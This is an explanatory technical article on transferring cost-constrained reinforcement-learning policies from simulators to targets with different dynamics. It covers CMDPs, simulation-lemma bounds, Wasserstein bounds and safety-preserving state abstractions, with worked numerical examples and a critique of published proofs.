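# Transferring safe reinforcement-learning policies from a simulator to an environment with different dynamics

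## Why a policy that is safe in simulation can be unsafe elsewhere

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The rule the agent uses to pick actions is its policy, written $\pi$. Training repeats this loop thousands or millions of times and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The agent learns that an action is bad by taking it, which can damage a walking robot or harm a patient who uses an insulin pump. Engineers therefore usually train the policy in a simulator before running it on the real machine.

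The source is the simulator, or any other controlled setting where unsafe actions do no harm, and the target is the setting where the policy must behave safely. Each has its own dynamics $P$, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and the two rarely match exactly. For example, the real floor may be smoother than the simulated one, or the real motor weaker. The same policy can then stay within its safety limit in the source but violate it in the target.

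### Reward, cost and a budget

The traditional way to discourage unsafe acts is to subtract points from the reward for each one. Somebody then has to guess how many points a collision is worth, and a wrong guess gives either a reckless robot or one that refuses to move. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps two accounts instead. ("Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.) The reward $r$ counts progress on the task, the cost $c$ counts harm, and the expected cost of a policy under dynamics $P$ is

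$$C_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. The same sum taken over rewards is $J_P(\pi)$, and the problem is to maximise it subject to $C_P(\pi) \le d$, where $d$ is the budget.

The designer decides what counts as a cost. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) assigns a four-legged robot a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint comes too near the end of its range. For a model race car, the cost of hitting an obstacle is the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash has a higher cost than a gentle touch.

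Whether a policy stays within its cost budget depends on the dynamics $P$, as an invented example shows. A robot crosses a corridor in 10 steps by one of two routes. The edge route, along a drop, earns a reward of 10, and the robot slips with probability $p$ at each step. The detour earns a reward of 6, and the robot slips with probability $p/4$ at each step. Each slip adds a cost of 1, and the robot then continues. With no discounting, the expected cost is $10p$ on the edge route and $2.5p$ on the detour, against a budget of 0.6.

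| Route | Reward | Cost in the simulator ($p = 0.05$) | Cost in the target ($p = 0.08$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Detour | 6 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Training in the simulator selects the edge route, which is the right choice there. In the target environment, the same route exceeds the cost budget by a third. The route is unacceptable whenever $p$ exceeds 0.06, so its safety margin was thin even in the simulator. Thin margins are typical of constrained optimisation, because when a policy can gain more reward by incurring more cost, the best policy uses nearly all of its cost budget.

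### A price on cost

A common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method. It puts a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on cost and maximises

$$J_P(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C_P(\pi) - d\big).$$

Nobody has to fix the price in advance. After each round of training the algorithm measures the cost and applies an update, which As and colleagues write as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C_P(\pi) - d)\big),$$

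with $\eta$ for the size of the adjustment. While the policy overspends, the price goes up, and once it underspends, the price comes down.

Suppose a learner trains in the corridor with $p = 0.08$, $\eta = 1$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ that starts at zero. The edge exceeds the cost budget by 0.2, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 each round the learner takes it. The edge scores $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and the detour $6 + 0.4\lambda$, so the detour scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 6.67, which takes 34 rounds. The detour's cost is below the budget, so $\lambda$ then falls to 6.4 and the learner returns to the edge. From then on it repeats the cycle edge, edge, detour. The average cost over a cycle is exactly the budget of 0.6, although two rounds in three exceed it. (A single policy that chose between the routes at random with suitable weights would achieve the same average, but this example excludes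 such mixtures.) This kind of oscillation is a known problem, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) lists numerical instability among the faults of constrained algorithms.

Some solvers don't use a Lagrange multiplier. CRPO, the one As and colleagues used most often, lowers cost in the next update if the estimated cost is over budget and raises reward otherwise. The difference hardly matters for transfer, since both kinds of solver respond to cost as measured in the simulator. In the simulated corridor, the edge costs 0.5, the multiplier stays at zero, and the training record contains no sign that a slip probability of 0.061 would be too high.

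### What changes between source and target

In most transfer experiments, "perturbed" dynamics means that the researchers changed a few numbers in a physics engine. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated robot to move about while avoiding hazards, then tested it on an 8-by-8 grid of mass and friction values, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times the training value. The cost limit in their simplest task was 5, but a policy trained without any added disturbance averaged a cost of about 317 over the 64 combinations and reached 805 in the worst one. These figures come from a single batch of training runs, so their order of magnitude is more reliable than their exact values.

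A simulator can differ from the target environment in more than mass and friction, which are just the most convenient parameters to vary. *Physical AI* (2026) adds inertia, compliance, and errors in the motors' gain (how much force a given command produces), torque limits, backlash and delay. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) singles out inaccurate modelling of physical contact, and notes that the numerical method used to advance the simulation in time also affects the gap. A simulator can also omit a force entirely, and changing the mass does not restore it. In their simulated tests, As and colleagues trained race-car policies on a simplified model with no interaction between tyre and ground, then evaluated them on a model with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics.

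The same group also tested policies on a real race car and a real quadruped. Their comparison policies had trained over many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, a technique called domain randomisation. These policies met the budget in simulation but went far over it on both robots, though there were only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the quadruped.

The problem also occurs outside robotics. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes care, where the policy recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb and clear it, and the policy cannot observe these traits. Policies that satisfied their constraints on the training patients frequently broke safety limits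 on new patients. The new patients were also simulated, so the failures did not depend on the added complications of a real clinic.

A change of dynamics should be distinguished from a change of task or sensors. Zubia and colleagues changed both the task and the sensors in their target environment. The robot had to reach a goal, which the source task did not require, and it had 16 extra distance readings for locating that goal. Deleting the extra readings gives the source policy the same kind of input it trained on, but no deletion can undo a change of friction. *Physical AI* describes a subtler case, the objective gap, in which the simulator's definition of success is wrong. The simulator counts a part as inserted when it has reached the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. Better friction estimates cannot fix this, so success has to be redefined. A dynamics gap calls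 for measuring the machine or training over varied dynamics. To find out whether the dynamics are at fault, one can replay the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the hardware and compare the responses.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robust algorithms, uses a finer division, with six places where a shift can enter: dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, timing, and the meaning of the scene (a moved goal, a different camera view). Delay is hard to classify in any such scheme. *Physical AI* groups it with motor errors, while *RobustRLlib* puts it under timing. If a command takes effect two steps late, the next state depends on an action chosen two steps earlier, so the current state and action are no longer enough to predict it. The policy therefore faces both different dynamics and an incomplete state. In the benchmark's locomotion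 test, delay cut the score by about two-thirds, because correcting a balancing gait too late leads to a fall.

An operator would at least notice that loss of reward, but cost can exceed its budget without any drop in reward. On a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, Chen and colleagues compared two policies that both scored 99.6% on performance. One kept within its joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none. The second policy was trained without a cost constraint, so the result does not show a constraint failing to transfer, but it does show that a good score in the target environment is no evidence of safety there.

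### Three meanings of "safe"

So far "safe" has meant that expected cost, an average over runs, stays within a budget $d$. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this does not guarantee that any particular run costs at most $d$. In the corridor, each slip costs 1 and the budget is 0.6, so every run with a slip exceeds the budget. The edge route is still acceptable in the simulator, even though about 40% of its runs ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) contain at least one slip.

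Someone who cares about those runs will want a limit on a different quantity, the probability of ever leaving a set of safe states. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which sets out seven kinds of constraint, relate the two by an inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe state}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe states}].$$

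The probability that a run reaches an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states per run, because a run with three unsafe states adds three to the total number of unsafe states but only one to the number of unsafe runs. A budget of 0.01 unsafe states per run therefore caps the probability at 1%. A budget of 0.6 caps it at 60%, which is a weak guarantee, and a budget above 1 gives no useful limit. Limiting the probability does not put the same limit on the expected number. If a robot slips in only one run in ten, but slips at all ten steps of that run, the probability is 10% and the expected number is 1. The two quantities are equal if only the first unsafe state in each run is counted, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* used this to turn a limit on probability into an ordinary CMDP.

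Averaging a constraint over time steps can also make a policy look safer than it is. On the simulated edge route, 95% of steps are free of slips, but only 60% of runs are. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that meeting such an averaged constraint is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe with a set probability, and tightens the constraint with a slack term to compensate. The strictest constraints in the survey by Wachi and colleagues must hold at every step with probability one. If no slips were allowed, neither corridor route would pass for any $p$ above zero. Constraints this strict usually reduce reward, and sometimes no policy can satisfy them.

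The third sense of "safe" concerns when the limit applies. Safety during learning, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines it, requires every policy the learner executes to have an expected cost within the budget. The Lagrangian learner in the corridor violates this requirement, running the edge route for 34 rounds before it first tries the detour. It has to exceed the budget first, because that is what raises the penalty on cost. Those rounds are harmless in a simulator, but each would mean real slips in the target environment. In the survey's table of algorithms, the best-known constrained methods, including the Lagrangian version of PPO, have no guarantee of safety either during training or after convergence.

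Even a safety guarantee that covers the learning period may limit only the average cost. Under the theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, all executed policies meet the expected-cost limit with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, but a single run may still exceed the limit. The choice of method depends on whether the requirement applies to the average or to every run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs cost budgets with CMDP methods, and it pairs the requirement never to leave a safe set with shields, which block or replace unsafe actions as they arise.

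All of these quantities depend on $P$. For example, moving the edge policy from the simulator to the target raises the share of runs with a slip from 40% to about 57%. A policy certified as safe in the simulator, under any of these definitions, therefore needs a new argument that it is safe in the target.

### What anyone can know about the target

The arguments available for a policy's safety depend on how much contact with the target is possible before the policy has to be safe there. The hardest case is zero-shot transfer, which As and colleagues define as learning a policy purely in the simulator that must satisfy $C_P(\pi) \le d$ under the real dynamics, with no earlier interaction with the real system. In the corridor, nobody has seen the robot slip in the target, so the designer must decide beforehand which values of $p$ to allow for. One way is to choose an uncertainty set $U$ of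 possible dynamics and require the policy to stay within the budget for every member. If $U$ runs from $p = 0.05$ to $p = 0.08$, the edge route does not meet this requirement.

Sometimes the policy may keep learning in the target, provided that it stays within its budget while learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) started a real machine with a policy derived from a simple simulator and continued training on the hardware. The final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the initial one, and the constraint held throughout. Zubia and colleagues also train in the target, where a safe policy from the source, called the guide, takes over from the learner when costs appear. Training in the target provides information about it, but learning how slippery the edge route is means trying it and accepting slips.

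In the remaining case, a safe policy is already running in the target, and its records can help decide whether a higher-reward candidate should replace it. Learning from a fixed set of records poses no risk in itself, as Wachi and colleagues point out, because the new policy never acts in the real environment while it is being learned. If the robot has taken the detour 100 times, it has taken 1,000 steps, and with $p = 0.08$ about 20 of them would be slips, a rate of 2% per step. Multiplying that rate by four gives the edge route's slip probability, 0.08, which rules out the edge before the robot has tried it. This assumes that the edge is four times as slippery as the detour in the target too, which records from the detour alone cannot confirm.

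## How far the safety cost can rise when the dynamics change

A designer who can quantify the difference between the source and target dynamics can use the simulation lemma to calculate how far a policy's expected cost could rise. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 to study exploration, and proofs about safe transfer still use versions of it.

The lemma compares one fixed policy $\pi$ under two dynamics. Let $P$ be the source dynamics and $P^*$ the target dynamics, and suppose both environments have the same states, actions, starting states and cost function.

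### From one step to the whole run

Let $V^*(s)$ be the future cost of state $s$: the expected discounted cost from $s$ onwards, including the cost in $s$ itself, when the policy runs in the target. Now imagine a run that starts in the simulator and switches to the target after $t$ steps. A run that switches at once costs $C_{P^*}(\pi)$ on average, and a run that never switches costs $C_P(\pi)$. The difference between them is the sum of the small changes that come from delaying the switch by one step, again and again. Each delay alters a single transition, the one out of $s_t$, which now follows $P$ instead of $P^*$. That changes the average future cost by the one-step error

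$$\delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(P^*(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\, V^*(s').$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the next state is on average costlier in the target than in the simulator. Adding up the delays, with the usual discount, gives

$$C_{P^*}(\pi) - C_P(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\big[\delta(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The sum counts the error at each state and action as often as the policy gets there in the simulator, with early visits counting for more. Researchers collect these weights in the visitation measure, also called the occupancy measure:

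$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr_{P,\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so $\nu$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends at each state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a starting state that the policy leaves at once and never revisits has a weight of 0.01. In this notation the difference is

$$C_{P^*}(\pi) - C_P(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\big[\delta(s,a)\big].$$

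The safety proof by As and colleagues uses this identity. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use it to work out how the simulator's accuracy affects the amount of target data needed to test a new policy. The identity is exact, but nobody can evaluate it before deployment, because $\delta$ contains the future cost in the target. The next step replaces $\delta$ with a quantity a designer might know.

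### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is also the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On the edge route in the corridor, the robot slips with probability 0.05 in the simulator and 0.08 in the target, so the distance is 0.03 at each step.

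Moving a share of probability raises the average future cost most when it goes from the cheapest state to the costliest. The one-step error is therefore at most the total variation distance times the range of future cost. If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, future cost lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the total variation distance averaged over $\nu$, this gives

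$$\big|C_{P^*}(\pi) - C_P(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The constant varies between papers. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has $2\gamma$ where this formula has $\gamma$, which gives a correct but looser bound. Other authors measure the mismatch as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, so they halve it in the formula.

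Relaxing the other assumptions also adds terms to the bound. If the starting-state distributions differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon_0$, Tangri and Calliess add $\varepsilon_0\, c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the cost function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon_c$ per step, the extra term is $\varepsilon_c/(1-\gamma)$.

### When the bound is useless

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice in the bound because an error can occur at every step and each error can affect every later step. This makes the bound very large for long tasks. With $c_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a mismatch of 0.01, the bound allows the cost to rise by 99, although the total cannot exceed 100. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it allows a rise of 0.9 out of a possible 10, which might be small enough to be useful.

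Part of this is bad accounting, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. The classic bound charges a fresh error of $\varepsilon$ at every step, as if a run that had already diverged could diverge again in full. After 200 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the charges add up to 200% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability that the two distributions over states still have in common. At least $1-\varepsilon$ of that share survives each step, so after 200 steps at least $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, is left. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the largest mismatch in any state rather than the average, their bound on the rise is

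$$c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The table compares the two formulas for $c_{\max} = 1$.

| $\gamma$ | Mismatch $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible cost | Classic bound on the rise | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 198 | 66.4 |

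The improvement is large only where the classic bound was already useless. No general formula can do better, because Lobel and Parr found a pair of two-state environments that reaches their bound exactly. In terms of cost, the simulated machine never breaks, while the real one breaks with probability 0.01 at each step and then costs 1 per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this one-percent mismatch raises the cost from 0 in the simulator to 49.7 in the real environment. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that improvements have to come from the objective used to learn the simulator, since the analysis cannot be made tighter.

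### How much a single error can cost

Most environments are kinder than that two-state example, and the corridor is one of them. A run there lasts 10 steps without discounting. Treat a slip as a state that the robot may land in, with the cost due on landing. At the first step the cost still to come could be anything from 0 to 10, at the second anything from 0 to 9, and at the last either 0 or 1. With a mismatch of 0.03 at every step, the crude bound on the edge route's rise in cost is

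$$0.03 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 0.03 \times 55 = 1.65.$$

The safety cost actually rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8. Tracking the shared probability, as Lobel and Parr do, lowers the bound only to 1.51.

Both figures allow for a slip that also raises the cost of later steps. In this corridor, though, a slip doesn't affect later steps, so it adds exactly 1 to the future cost whenever it happens. With this range of 1, the bound is $0.03 \times 1$ at each of 10 steps, or 0.3, which is exact.

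If a slip instead drops the robot over the edge, it incurs a safety cost of 1 for that step and for every step left in the run. The edge route then has a cost of 2.38 in the simulator and 3.50 in the target. The mismatch is still 0.03, but the cost rises by 1.12, nearly four times as much as before. A designer who wants a usable bound therefore needs to know how well the robot recovers from a mistake, as well as how accurate the simulator is.

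### Mismatch matters only where the policy goes

In the classic bound, $\varepsilon$ is an average over the visitation measure, so an error in a state that the policy never visits has no weight. If a robot always takes the detour, even a large simulator error at the edge of the corridor does not affect its cost.

A three-state example by As and colleagues shows how much the averaging can matter. The agent starts every run in the same state and chooses between two actions. It then lands either in a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step forever, or in one where both are zero. Their formulas work for any mismatch up to 0.25. The table uses a mismatch of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, and gives the probability of landing in the costly state, followed by the expected cost.

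| Action | In the simulator | In the target |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.51, cost 50.49 | 0.52, cost 51.48 |
| Cautious | 0.50, cost 49.50 | 0.51, cost 50.49 |

Training in the simulator selects the risky action because it earns more reward and just meets the budget of 50.49 there. The policy then exceeds the budget in the target environment. The example was built by As and colleagues to show that this can happen however small the mismatch in dynamics is.

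The example is also a good test of the bound. With the largest mismatch, 0.01, the bound on the rise is 99. But the dynamics differ only in the starting state, which has a weight of 0.01, so the average mismatch is 0.0001. Using this average gives a bound of 0.99, which is exactly the true rise.

The bound counts visits in the simulator, but it still accounts for a policy that ends up somewhere quite different in the target. To reach an unfamiliar state, the policy must first leave a familiar one through a transition that the simulator got wrong, and the one-step error for that transition includes the full future cost of wherever it leads. The calculation also works with visits counted in the target and future cost taken from the simulator, but then somebody has to run the policy in the target to count the visits. Both versions average the error over one policy's visits, so a small mismatch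 measured along the detour is no evidence that the mismatch is small along the edge.

### When states have distances between them

Total variation distance does not measure how far apart two states are. Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot will stop 1.000 metres along a track, and the real robot stops at 1.001 metres. The two distributions do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum, even though the simulator is off by only 1 millimetre.

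The Wasserstein distance handles this better. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand. The distance is the least average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other, which for the robot on the track is 0.001 metres. To convert metres into cost, one needs a limit on how fast future cost can change from one state to the next. This is the Lipschitz condition:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \;\le\; L_C\, \|s - s'\|.$$

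The one-step error is then at most $L_C$ times the Wasserstein distance $D_W$. As and colleagues prove the resulting bound for an average over many simulators. For a single simulator it is

$$C_{P^*}(\pi) \;\le\; C_P(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\big[D_W(P, P^*)(s,a)\big].$$

As a made-up example, suppose the simulator is off by a millimetre at every step and future cost changes by at most 5 per metre. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost can then rise by at most 0.495. The total variation bound for the same robot, with $c_{\max} = 1$, is 9,900.

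The formula shows only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but $L_C$ can contribute a second, since a small change in position may affect all later costs. If we set the distance between any two different states to 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, $L_C$ becomes the range of future cost, and the formula reduces to the earlier bound.

The Lipschitz condition is demanding because a robot can have very different futures from nearly identical positions, such as one centimetre before a drop and one centimetre past it. In their theorem, As and colleagues assume the condition for every policy, in the real environment and in all the simulated ones. Yet the cost they gave their four-legged robot jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold. Future cost includes the cost of the present state, so it will generally jump there too, and no finite $L_C$ can satisfy the condition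 at a jump. Their robot still stayed within its budget, but strictly speaking the theorem does not explain this result.

### Training to a tighter budget

Suppose a designer trusts some bound $B$ on the rise in cost. Any policy that satisfies

$$C_P(\pi) \le d - B$$

in the simulator will then satisfy $C_{P^*}(\pi) \le d$ in the target. In the three-state example the budget drops from 50.49 to 49.50. The risky action no longer qualifies, while the cautious one costs exactly 49.50 in the simulator and 50.49 in the target, so it uses the whole of the real budget and no more.

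In the corridor, the exact value $B = 0.3$ leaves a training budget of 0.3. The edge route, with a cost of 0.5, exceeds this budget, while the detour, with a cost of 0.125, stays within it. With the crude value of 1.65, the training budget would be −1.05, which no policy could meet because costs cannot be negative.

This failure comes partly from applying the edge's margin to every policy. On the detour, the slip probabilities are 0.0125 and 0.02, a mismatch of 0.0075, so the crude bound on the rise in cost is only 0.41. Adding this to the simulated cost of 0.125 gives about 0.54, which is within the budget of 0.6. The crude bound can therefore certify the detour if each policy has its own margin. As and colleagues get this effect by adding a penalty for mismatch to the cost of each step.

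A tighter budget usually reduces reward, sometimes unnecessarily. The bound limits the size of the change in cost and is the same whether the cost rises or falls. If the real edge were less slippery than the simulated one, with $p = 0.02$, the mismatch would still be 0.03 and the tightened budget would still exclude the edge. The robot would give up 4 points of reward to avoid a route whose real cost is 0.2. Tangri and Calliess point out that the gap reduces the safety margin only when the simulator underestimates the cost.

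The margin can also vary over time if the target keeps changing. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) argues that the probability of an unsafe state grows at most in proportion to the size of a change. The argument again assumes a Lipschitz condition, and he only sketches the proof. His method forecasts the next change and lowers the permitted risk of each action when that change is larger than those the learner has recovered from before. In simulated merging traffic, a version that also adjusted the reward reduced the share of unsafe steps from 6.9% to 4.4% in the 1,000 steps after a change. But the traffic pattern changed every two steps on average, so the result shows lower risk in frequently changing traffic more than recovery from any one change.

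All of this requires a value for $B$, which is hard to obtain. As and colleagues acknowledge that both $L_C$ and the distance to the real dynamics are unknown in advance, and that estimating them takes data from the real system, which a zero-shot method does not have. They must also assume that some policy satisfies the stricter constraint. If none does, they advise improving the simulator or learning safely in the target environment.

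## What the policy must observe for safety to carry over

The bounds on the rise in cost assume that source and target have the same states. A real target often supplies sensor readings that the simulator lacked, and a policy can only process the kind of input it trained on, so someone has to provide a mapping $\sigma$ from each target state to a source state. In the target, the robot observes $s$, computes $\sigma(s)$ and takes the action that the source policy $\pi$ picks for $\sigma(s)$. The combined policy $\pi\circ\sigma$ works only if source and target have the same actions.

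The experiments by Zubia and colleagues in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated test environments, use the simplest kind of mapping, in which $\sigma$ deletes the target's 16 extra goal readings. This leaves the 44 numbers that the robot received in the source: 16 distance readings for fixed hazards, 16 for movable obstacles, and 12 from sensors for speed, acceleration, rotation and magnetic field. But a mapping could also delete the hazard readings, and the robot would then drive into hazards. Each mapping must therefore be tested for whether it discards anything that matters for safety.

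### Merging only states with equal future cost

Deleting a reading merges states, because two target states that differ only in that reading become the same source state. Let $Q^c_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. A mapping is a cost-preserving abstraction if

$$\sigma(s)=\sigma(s') \;\Rightarrow\; Q^c_\pi(s,a)=Q^c_\pi(s',a)\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and policy } \pi.$$

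The papers call this property $Q^c$-irrelevance, after a classification of abstractions that Li, Walsh and Littman published in 2006. The readings that such a mapping keeps form the safety-relevant observation space, the part of the target environment's observations that is enough to predict future safety cost.

Taken literally, this definition excludes the mapping of Zubia and colleagues, although they write that their mapping easily meets it. Two states can be identical except that the goal lies behind a hazard in one and in open space in the other. A policy that drives straight at the goal has a higher future cost in the first state, so the definition forbids merging them. The problem is that the definition requires equal future cost under every policy. A policy from the source does not observe the goal, so its future cost is the same in both states. It is enough to require equality for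 policies of the form $\pi\circ\sigma$, and the proofs of safe transfer use nothing more.

Merging the states also requires new dynamics and a new cost function for the groups. Give each target state $s$ a weight $\omega(s)$, so that the weights within each group of merged states add up to 1. For groups $g$ and $g'$, the abstracted task has

$$P^\dagger(g'\mid g,a)=\sum_{s\in g}\omega(s)\sum_{s'\in g'}P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad c^\dagger(g,a)=\sum_{s\in g}\omega(s)\,c(s,a).$$

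Each is a weighted average over the states in the group. The key lemma is that the average keeps the expected cost intact:

$$Q^{c,\dagger}_{\pi}(\sigma(s),a)=Q^{c}_{\pi\circ\sigma}(s,a).$$

The proof starts from the equation for a target state's future cost, which is its immediate cost plus the discounted future cost of the next state. Taking the weighted average of this equation over the states in a group leaves the left side unchanged, because those states all have the same future cost. On the right, the immediate costs average to $c^\dagger$, and the transition probabilities average to $P^\dagger$ because the future cost of the next state depends only on its group. The result is the equation that defines future cost in the abstracted task. This equation has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the future costs in the target and abstracted tasks are equal.

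The lemma covers only averages. Suppose one state costs 1 now and ends the run, while another costs nothing now, costs 1 at the next step and then ends the run. Without discounting, both have a future cost of 1, so a mapping may merge them. With equal weights, the merged state costs 0.5 now and has a 50% chance of costing another 1 at the next step. Every real run costs exactly 1, but the abstracted runs only average 1, with half costing 0.5 and half costing 1.5. A designer who wants to limit the probability of a high-cost run needs a stricter rule for merging.

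### Transfer with the same safety dynamics

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, turned this lemma into a transfer theorem. Suppose the source is the abstracted version of the target, and its budget $d_{\text{source}}$ is no larger than the target's budget $d_{\text{target}}$. Then any policy that is safe in the source is also safe in the target. The proof is one line:

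$$Q^{c,\text{target}}_{\pi\circ\sigma}(s,a)=Q^{c,\text{source}}_{\pi}(\sigma(s),a)\le d_{\text{source}}\le d_{\text{target}}.$$

The equality follows from the lemma, the first inequality from the assumption that the policy is safe in the source, and the second from the source budget being no larger than the target budget. This argument assumes that the budget applies to every state and first action. If the budget limits only the average over starting states, the probabilities of the merged starting states must also match between the source and the target.

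The theorem makes a strong assumption about the simulator. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues construct the source from the target using the weighted averages above, so its safety dynamics are correct by definition. Engineers can't build a simulator this way without already knowing the target's true dynamics. The theorem therefore covers a target that has extra sensors and a new task, but the same friction, mass and motors.

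Even then, a safe source policy may be useless for the task. If the target environment rewards the robot for reaching a goal, a policy that doesn't observe the goal will reach it only by luck. Yang and colleagues use the source policy as a guide to keep a second policy safe while it learns the task.

### Transfer with different dynamics

Zubia and colleagues dropped the assumption of equal dynamics. The target now has one of the dynamics in an uncertainty set $U$, and each member $P$ of the set yields its own abstracted dynamics $P^\dagger$. The set must be bounded, meaning that no two members are more than some fixed distance apart, and $\sigma$ must keep it bounded. The source budget may again be no larger than the target budget. Their theorem says that some radius $\delta$ then exists with the following property: if $\pi$ is safe under all dynamics within distance $\delta$ of the source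 dynamics, then $\pi\circ\sigma$ is safe in the target under every member of $U$. (This $\delta$ is a single number, unlike the one-step error $\delta(s,a)$ in the simulation lemma.)

In the proof, $\delta$ is the largest distance between the source dynamics and any $P^\dagger$. A policy that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the source is therefore safe under each $P^\dagger$. The lemma then transfers the policy's cost from the abstracted task back to the target.

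Zubia and colleagues leave the measure of distance open, so the existence of $\delta$ can be trivial. Under total variation, for example, no two distributions are more than 1 apart, so every uncertainty set is bounded and $\delta=1$ always works. But a policy that is safe within a radius of 1 must be safe under any dynamics. The theorem is useful only with a much smaller $\delta$, and finding one requires knowing how far the target can be from the source.

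The radius can quickly become too large, as the corridor example shows. The edge slips with probability 0.05 in the simulator, so an uncertainty set that runs up to $p=0.08$ needs $\delta=0.03$. If only the slip probabilities can be wrong, the detour's can rise from 0.0125 in the simulator to 0.0425 within this radius. Its cost is then at most 0.425, which is within the budget of 0.6. If the set runs up to $p=0.10$, the radius grows to 0.05, and the detour's slip probability can reach 0.0625. Its cost can then reach 0.625, which is over the budget. No policy is safe within this radius, although the detour never costs more than 0.25 under any dynamics actually in the set. This happens because the radius allows the detour as much error as the edge, as a single safety margin for all policies would.

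Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that a safe policy may not exist when $\delta$ is large. They suggest searching for the largest radius below $\delta$ that some policy can satisfy, or settling for a conservative policy that should at least reduce violations. Neither option keeps the guarantee for all of $U$. A robot that never moves satisfies the theorem in their own environments, where they say a safe policy is easy to find because the robot can always choose an action without cost.

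The mapping $\sigma$ must also be cost-preserving under every member of $U$. Suppose the corridor robot carries a thermometer. If the building never freezes, deleting the temperature reading is harmless. But if $U$ also contains dynamics with ice on the floor, temperature predicts slips, and deleting it merges states with different future costs. Enlarging the uncertainty set can therefore enlarge the set of sensors that the policy must keep.

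The proof also has a gap. It bounds the policy's cost using the source's cost function, then applies the lemma, which concerns the abstracted target cost $c^\dagger$. None of the stated assumptions makes the two costs equal. If the source cost were zero everywhere, every policy would be safe in the source under any dynamics and with any radius, so the theorem would wrongly imply that every policy is safe in the target. Assuming that the source cost is at least $c^\dagger$ for every state and action fixes this. Yang and colleagues don't have this problem, because they define the source cost as the weighted average of the target cost. The experiments by Zubia and colleagues are also unaffected, since the robot has to avoid the same hazards in source and target. But anybody who applies the theorem elsewhere has to check that the simulator's cost function measures harm the same way as the target's.

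### Finding the variables that matter

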